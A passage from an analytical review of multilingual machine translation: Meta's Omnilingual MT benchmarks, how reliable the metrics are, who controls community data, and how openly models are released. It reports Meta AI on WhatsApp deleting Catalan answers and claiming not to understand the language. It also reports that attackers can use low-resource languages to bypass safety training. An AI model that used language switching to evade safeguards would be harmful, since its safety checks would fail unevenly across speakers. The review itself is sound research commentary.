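No other metric did better in any row, but this one is least reliable when the output is in a less-resourced language, which is where developers most need it. The researchers suspect that the encoder works well on source sentences, which are normally correct, and less well on translations that contain errors. The correlations are calculated within each translation direction, so they do not establish that a score of 0.5 in Wolof means the same as 0.5 in French, as a fair comparison between languages requires.

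Metrics have a cruder fault as well: they often fail to notice that the output is in the wrong language. A system asked for a small language may answer in a larger relative. An encoder designed to ignore differences between languages will tend to treat that as a good match, since the meaning is right, but it is useless to someone who reads only the small language. Alastruey and colleagues correct for this with GlotLID, a program that identifies languages:

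adjusted score = quality score × GlotLID's confidence that the text is in the requested language

As a hypothetical example, a fluent answer in the wrong language might have a quality score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.05, so its adjusted score would be 0.04. In the high- to low-resource direction, this correction raised the best correlation of any metric that works without a reference from 0.32 to 0.47.

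Automatic metrics are less reliable at distinguishing closely related languages. English to Egyptian Arabic had one of the lowest correlations between automatic scores and human ratings, partly because human raters marked systems down for answering in Modern Standard Arabic and the metrics did not. Metrics also give too little weight to errors in key words. One system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as "One of the tomatoes grew bigger", and the automatic scores penalised it less than the rating guidelines require.

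### How well the 2026 models do

Omnilingual MT includes two kinds of model, both built on LLaMA 3, Meta's general language model. OMT-LLaMA comes in sizes up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and can translate into more than 1,000 languages. OMT-NLLB has 3 billion parameters and accepts almost any language as input, but translates into only about 250. The table gives chrF++ scores on BOUQuET for the 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA and for NLLB-200.

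| Resource level of the other language | Into English: OMT-LLaMA | Into English: NLLB-200 | From English: OMT-LLaMA | From English: NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65.1 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Mid | 53.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Low | 38.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Extremely low | 27.6 | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Zero | 21.6 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 13.2 |

When translating from English, the newer model scores clearly higher than NLLB-200 for low-resource languages and slightly higher for extremely low-resource ones. It scores a little lower at the other three levels, and for zero-resource languages it also trails the general-purpose LLaMA 3 with 70 billion parameters (14.3). The zero-resource differences matter little. Unrelated texts share some letter sequences by chance, so scores of 12 to 14 probably mean that none of the systems is much use for these languages.

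Scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable, but the first two columns avoid this problem because the output is always English. Those scores also fall steeply, so the systems understand the languages at the bottom of the scale poorly. They are even worse at generating text in them. When the team translated the Bible from English into 1,560 languages, the older systems' output became almost random after 300 to 400 languages, compared with about 1,200 for the new models. The new models therefore extend to many more languages, but output that is merely better than random is still far from usable.

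For understanding, the team set two thresholds on the human scale. An average of 2.5 is "passable", meaning that the core of a sentence usually gets through, and 3.5 is "good". OMT-LLaMA reaches the lower threshold for 440 languages, against 221 for NLLB-200. All three models compared, including NLLB-200, reach the higher one for only about 130. More languages have therefore moved from bad to passable since 2022, but the number with good translation has hardly changed. The paper's abstract describes the models as close to solving "understanding" for the 1,600 languages, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. In the results section, the team concedes that it is far from solving translation for smaller languages.

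The ratings for those 440 languages are predicted, not given by people. The team scored translations of the Bible with MetricX and converted the scores into ratings using a curve fitted to the languages and texts in Met-BOUQuET. The counts depend on that curve also holding for hundreds of other languages and for scripture.

The human ratings are better evidence, though for fewer languages. Here "high" includes mid-resource languages.

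| Direction | Directions tested | Mean rating, Omnilingual MT | Mean rating, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High to high | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| High to low | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low to high | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Low to low | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

Omnilingual MT had the higher mean in 44 of the 57 directions and never trailed by more than 0.3 points. The baseline's score of 1.61 shows the gap between understanding and generation, and Omnilingual MT made its largest gain there. Both systems got the lowest mark on most of their translations from Spanish to Tzotzil and from Hausa to Central Kanuri.

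These averages are somewhat too high for both sides because they exclude several translation directions, which the team cancelled after more than 80% of the first batch received the lowest score. The winning side also combines more than one model. For each direction, the researchers entered the version with the best automatic scores, and in a few cases this was the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 supplied with relevant example translations.

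### The Bible, fluency and missing competitors

The claim to 1,600 languages is based mainly on the Bible, because no other text exists in so many. The team trained on the other books and kept the Gospel of John, the least similar of the four Gospels, for testing. About 30% of its verses still have a close counterpart elsewhere in the Bible, and John itself may have been in a model's web training data. A good score is also weak evidence of how well the system would translate a text message or a clinic's instructions. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their automatic metrics can measure grammar or naturalness in most of these languages, so they cannot say how many of the translations into them are good enough.

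The comparison also depends on the choice of baselines, all of which are models that anyone can download. In the human comparison, they came from a list of five that included Google's Gemma-3-27B but not NLLB-200. The paper has no results for the leading proprietary models, and the researchers admit that better prompts might have helped the baselines.

Later studies suggest that this omission matters. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia published in October, scored translations with MetricX, on which 0 is best and 25 worst. The proprietary Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna led with 2.4 for high-resource languages and 3.5 for low-resource ones. Gemma-3-27B was close for high-resource languages, at 2.9, but scored 6.1 for low-resource ones. An appendix to *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat with NLLB-200 in 40 languages and reports that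 a judge, another GPT model, preferred GPT-5.2-chat 94.8% of the time. The judge may be biased toward its own family's style, but the margin is wide.

Proprietary models still translate some languages better than others. In *M-GATE* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 0.82 out of 1 on difficult translations in the benchmark's third tier of languages, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.81. Both scored much higher in Maltese (0.88 and 0.92) than in Quechua (0.64 and 0.63) or Fijian (0.65 and 0.62).

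*TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) also supports Meta's view that small specialised models can beat large general ones. It reports that its small models did better on African languages than general-purpose models "even at frontier scale". The developers selected training data with tools that overlap with the test metrics, so the result could be partly circular, but this is less likely because two proprietary models acting as judges produced the same ranking. Omnilingual MT's lead over open models is well supported. There is no strong evidence that it beats the best systems available in late 2026, because none of these results compares it with a proprietary model on the same sentences.

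### Can translation stand in for other abilities?

People use language models for much more than translation, but few languages have tests for anything else. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared how well 14 models translate with how well they do on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and comprehension. Microsoft's Phi-4, which they treat as representative, generally did well on the benchmarks in the languages it translated well. The median correlation between its translation and benchmark scores was 0.87 to 0.91 across three neural metrics of translation quality. They recommend translation as a cheap first screen, followed by task-specific tests where needed.

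Uppadhyay and colleagues see relying on translation as part of the problem. In their audit, the ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three. For the least-resourced group, translation made up 29% of the tests and sentiment or other classification 25%, while coding, safety and following instructions made up about 1% each. They consider this range of tests far too narrow to support claims of general competence.

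The two positions are closer than they look, because using translation scores to screen models does not imply that a model that passes is competent at other tasks. They differ on what the correlation shows. A model does worse at everything in a language that is scarce in its training data, so translation scores can identify its weak languages without measuring any other skill. Some of the correlation also comes from shared test material. One of the strongest results, 0.94 across 115 languages, is for a reading test whose passages come from FLORES-200, which is also used to test translation. The correlation is weakest, at 0.62, for INCLUDE, which tests knowledge in local contexts. If that pattern is general, translation scores are a poorer guide to how well a model answers the questions that people in a particular place are likely to ask.

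Issaka and colleagues had the models translate from English into each language, but in most of their benchmarks the model only chooses among answers already written. Translation scores may therefore underrate a model that understands a language but cannot write it. They could also overrate a specialised translator such as Omnilingual MT, whose high scores are no evidence that it can reason or give safe advice in the same language. Researchers can check how well translation scores predict other abilities only in languages that already have other tests. By Issaka and colleagues' count, fewer than 30 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine-translated, so the accuracy of this shortcut is unknown for nearly all the languages that would depend on it.

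## Does covering more languages make AI fairer to the people who speak them?

Slightly less than half of the world's people speak one of the 20 largest languages as their first language, and about 88% speak one of the 200 largest as a first or second language. Alastruey and colleagues take these estimates from SIL International, which catalogues the world's languages. A system that covers the 200 largest languages can therefore already reach most people in some language, though often not their own. Expanding coverage from 200 to 1,600 languages matters most to the roughly one billion people who speak none of those 200, and to people who now have to manage in a second language.

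The best argument for Costa-jussà's approach is that most of the world's 7,000 languages would otherwise have no system at all. Nobody is likely to build a separate translator for a language whose only translated text is the Bible, but a shared system can apply what it has learned from larger, related languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for speech recognition in *Omnilingual ASR*, a sister project at Meta that Costa-jussà did not co-author. They argue that leaving a language out is itself a decision. Recorded folktales and speeches stay unsearchable, and younger speakers may drift towards languages that have digital tools.

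Cost is the other part of the argument. Omnilingual MT's models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, translate as well as or better than a general model with 70 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the large model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, while the small ones need 2 to 16, which a single graphics card can hold. Smaller models matter because, as Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, data and computing power tend to be scarce in the same places. They add that ChatGPT breaks text in less-resourced scripts into more tokens, the fragments a model processes, which makes the same content slower and more expensive to handle. The Omnilingual team enlarged its models' vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and improved the handling of underserved scripts, which should reduce the extra time and expense.

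Poor coverage can also do damage. *Lost in translation* (2026), a Global Voices opinion piece, warns that error-filled machine translations end up on the web, where developers collect them as training data. In its experiments, the Omnilingual team had a model translate text in many languages and trained on the resulting pairs. These machine-made pairs helped at every resource level, but for the least-resourced languages the benefit peaked when the pairs made up 10% to 20% of the training mix, while better-resourced languages generally kept improving up to 75%. The least-resourced languages still depend on text that people have written and translated, so it matters who supplies that text and on what terms.

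### Who controls the data?

Some critics hold that equity depends less on how many languages a system covers than on who owns the data, sets the goals and judges the results. In *From Data Scarcity to Data Care*, Antonijević Ubois (2025) develops this view from interviews with ten people who work on language technology for Serbian. Her Data Care framework, which she describes as stewardship rather than extraction, rests on the four CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Teams following it would address bias while choosing and labelling texts, rather than after training a model. They would look for missing dialects and social groups, record why they chose each source, and give humanities scholars an equal say over data, evaluation and governance.

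Her interviewees also want "native" models, trained on Serbian itself. They think multilingual models learn Serbian only superficially, and that public bodies should not depend on foreign companies to host their systems. Antonijević Ubois (2026), in *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, presents this as a choice between getting quick results from multilingual models and building native ones more slowly. A native model can at least be attempted for Serbian, which has about 11 million speakers, two state supercomputers and 7 to 9 billion words of collected text, though English models train on trillions. Most of the languages in Omnilingual MT have no comparable resources, so a native model is not a realistic alternative for them.

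The interviews also suggest that local control is not enough. One team twice failed to get state funding for Serbian language tools, and the feedback included "everyone works in English". International reviewers rated the application highly, but the national committee did not. Another interviewee said that Serbia's state-funded AI institute trained a model on OpenAI content machine-translated into Serbian, and that as a result the model produces made-up words such as *affekcija*, from the English "affection".

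In *COACT*, Petti, Claus and colleagues propose giving communities a say much earlier. Their roadmap for language technology has five stages: planning, fieldwork, development, deployment and maintenance. During fieldwork, researchers and the community decide together whether to build anything. They also agree on who owns the data, preferably in writing, and the community keeps access to the data and control over its use. Later, community members help choose the model and the measures of success, and they can choose to maintain the system themselves.

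The proposal draws on a "ladder of participation" that rises from manipulation, through informing and consulting, to partnership and citizen control. Petti and colleagues report that most participatory AI projects stop at informing or consulting. They concede that meaningful participation can be slow and costly. They compiled their roadmap from published advice rather than from a project, so it is hard to know whether anyone could follow it for hundreds of languages at once.

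Meta's teams have partial answers. Alastruey and colleagues define "underserved languages" by what the speakers lack, but the speakers did not write the definition.

Meta's Language Technology Partner Program, launched in February 2025, is more substantial. In *Announcing the Language Technology Partner Program*, Meta asks for partners who can supply at least 10 hours of transcribed speech, 200 or more sentences of text, and sets of translated sentences. In return, partners get technical workshops with Meta's researchers, and Meta promises to make the resulting models open source "when released". The Government of Nunavut in Canada agreed to share data in Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun. Meta also invited anyone to add translations to an open benchmark, evidently BOUQuET. By March 2026, partners had contributed 18 sources and about 1.4 million sentence pairs to Omnilingual MT. This is far less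 than the roughly 600 million sentences of Bible text, but it adds material other than scripture.

Keren and colleagues on the speech team did more, working with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers, and letting those speakers choose among more than 1,500 prompts. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended with a detailed account of how local species nest. Meta also supported outside projects, including Mozilla's Common Voice, which more than 170 new language communities joined. The researchers asked proficient speakers to check samples from 206 languages, and the checks found data with the wrong language label in 20 of them. Speakers can catch such errors far more easily than engineers who don't know the language.

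Communities get training, sometimes pay, and better data in their own languages. Meta's announcement does not offer them a vote on whether to build a system or what it should be for, or a right to withdraw their data later. On the ladder of participation, this is consultation with some partnership, although a government such as Nunavut's may have negotiated more. Open release also conflicts to some extent with "authority to control", because once a community's translations are public, anyone can use them, including companies the community might have refused.

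### What Meta has released

Partners who give data in exchange for open models need those models to be released. Meta's record on this is mixed, and the best-documented argument about it concerns SeamlessM4T, which translates speech and text in up to about 100 languages. Its developers tested it for gender bias with Multilingual HolisticBias and used MinTox to reduce added toxicity. Costa-jussà developed both with colleagues.

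When *Nature* published the system in January 2025, Science Media Centre Spain's *Meta designs artificial intelligence model capable of instant speech-to-speech translation* (2025) collected reactions from specialists. Víctor Etxebarria of the University of the Basque Country objected that independent researchers could not reproduce, test or improve the technology, only connect to it remotely. He also said it did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose.

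Etxebarria was wrong about remote access. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (2025), the *Nature* paper, lists downloadable weights (the trained parameters) for two sizes of model, with code for running and adapting them. Pablo Haya Coll, another of the specialists, noted that Meta had made the system openly available in August 2023. Etxebarria was right about the definition, because Meta allows only non-commercial use, and partly right about reproduction. Researchers can use Meta's metadata to recreate 470,000 hours of matched speech and translations, but the list of released material does not include the 4.5 million hours of audio used to train the improved speech encoder. A university can therefore study and adapt SeamlessM4T but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and the licence prevents a start-up from using it to sell a Swahili service.

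Maite Martín of the University of Jaén was more favourable. She praised the developers for sharing their tools with researchers and for including languages such as Maltese and Swahili, which earlier advances had left behind, though she noted that quality was still lower than for well-resourced languages. The results partly support her praise. For speech in low-resource languages translated into English text, the average BLEU score was 28.2, against 18.0 for the previous best direct system. But Maltese is an official language of the European Union and Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, so their inclusion is weak evidence about what happens to much smaller languages.

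Meta has released different things for each of its recent systems.

| System | Model weights | Data |
|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | Yes, for non-commercial use | Metadata for recreating matched speech |
| Omnilingual ASR | Yes | Speech corpus covering over 300 languages |
| Omnilingual MT, as of March 2026 | No | BOUQuET and Met-BOUQuET |

The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI systems are, describes the published data for Omnilingual ASR as a small fraction of what Meta trained it on. Anyone can still download and run the model. Omnilingual MT was less open. Alastruey and colleagues admit that they do not describe their training data fully enough for others to replicate the work, but say "we are sharing the model" makes up for this. In an online discussion that month, *Meta's Omnilingual MT for 1,600 Languages*, a commenter writing as one of the authors said the team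 had been unable to release the weights for reasons outside its control, and hoped this would change.

This weakens the argument from cost, because a translation model small enough to run on a clinic's own computer is no use to a clinic that cannot download it. This also leaves the partners who supplied text for Omnilingual MT without the main thing Meta offered in return.

### Catalan on WhatsApp

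A model that can write in a language may still not serve the people who speak it. *WhatsApp AI refuses to respond in Catalan (despite knowing it)* (2025), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, described how Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, responded to users who wrote to it in Catalan in July 2025. It began to answer in Catalan, usually well enough, but within a fraction of a second it deleted the answer and replaced it with a message that it did not yet understand the language.

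Catalan has more than 10 million speakers but was not among the 13 languages Meta AI officially supported. The assistant refused Catalan, including in tests from Poland, Romania and the Netherlands, but had no such restriction in the United States. It also refused Basque, Galician and Greek, yet accepted Asturian and Aragonese, which are much smaller. Lack of ability can't explain this pattern, which looks more like the result of a filter that detected some unsupported languages and missed others. All ten of the other chatbots the columnist tried accepted Catalan.

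In late November 2025, Meta AI began accepting Catalan, without any announcement. Ara's *The race for AI to speak Catalan is heating up* (2025) suggests that competition played a part, since Google had announced Catalan support for Gemini about a week earlier. This is plausible, but the column's only evidence is the timing. It also points out that Catalan speakers now depend on "switches located in California", which a company could turn off.

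The refusal and the reversal were both Meta's product decisions, and neither column connects Costa-jussà with them. But they are relevant to a question she and Maite Melero Nogués asked in 2020, about what would have to happen for AI to communicate in Catalan. Besides better data and models, this required a company's permission.

Tests of translation quality cannot detect this kind of exclusion, because they measure the model, not the service. Open weights would help, since another organisation could offer the language if Meta did not. But that organisation's service would not be inside WhatsApp, where many people will first use AI.

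### Language gaps as safety gaps

Peppin and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argue that unequal language coverage is also a safety problem. Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, so a model may give a harmful answer in another language that it would refuse to give in English. Some speakers of that language will come across such answers without looking for them. Attackers can also use a neglected language to get around safeguards, which puts everyone at risk.

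Shen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 produced more harmful content and followed instructions less well in lower-resource languages. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap may be different in current models. Cohere has shown that developers can narrow it. When Cohere trained its multilingual model Aya 101 to refuse harmful requests, human experts judged that harmful responses fell by 78% to 89%. If developers add languages without such safety training, wider coverage could expose more people to harm.

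Much of this agrees with Costa-jussà's work. She too measures harm language by language, and her teams build tests alongside their models, as Peppin and colleagues recommend. Peppin's group also warns that translated safety tests are unreliable because a dangerous request can lose its harmful intent in translation. BOUQuET's designers chose not to start from English for a related reason.

But the safety argument comes from Peppin and colleagues, and it covers behaviour that Costa-jussà's tests for added toxicity do not. A translation system should preserve a threat, but a chatbot should refuse to write one, so a low rate of added toxicity is no evidence that a chatbot is safe in the same language. Peppin and colleagues want chatbot safety tests to include local harms. For one such dataset, Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and mark whether each harm was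 recognised worldwide or depended on local culture or history.

They also want governments to fund access to computing power and long-term data work in endangered languages. They want governments to encourage developers to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each. Costa-jussà's team cannot yet fully report the performance of OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier, because the team has not validated it in most of the languages it covers.
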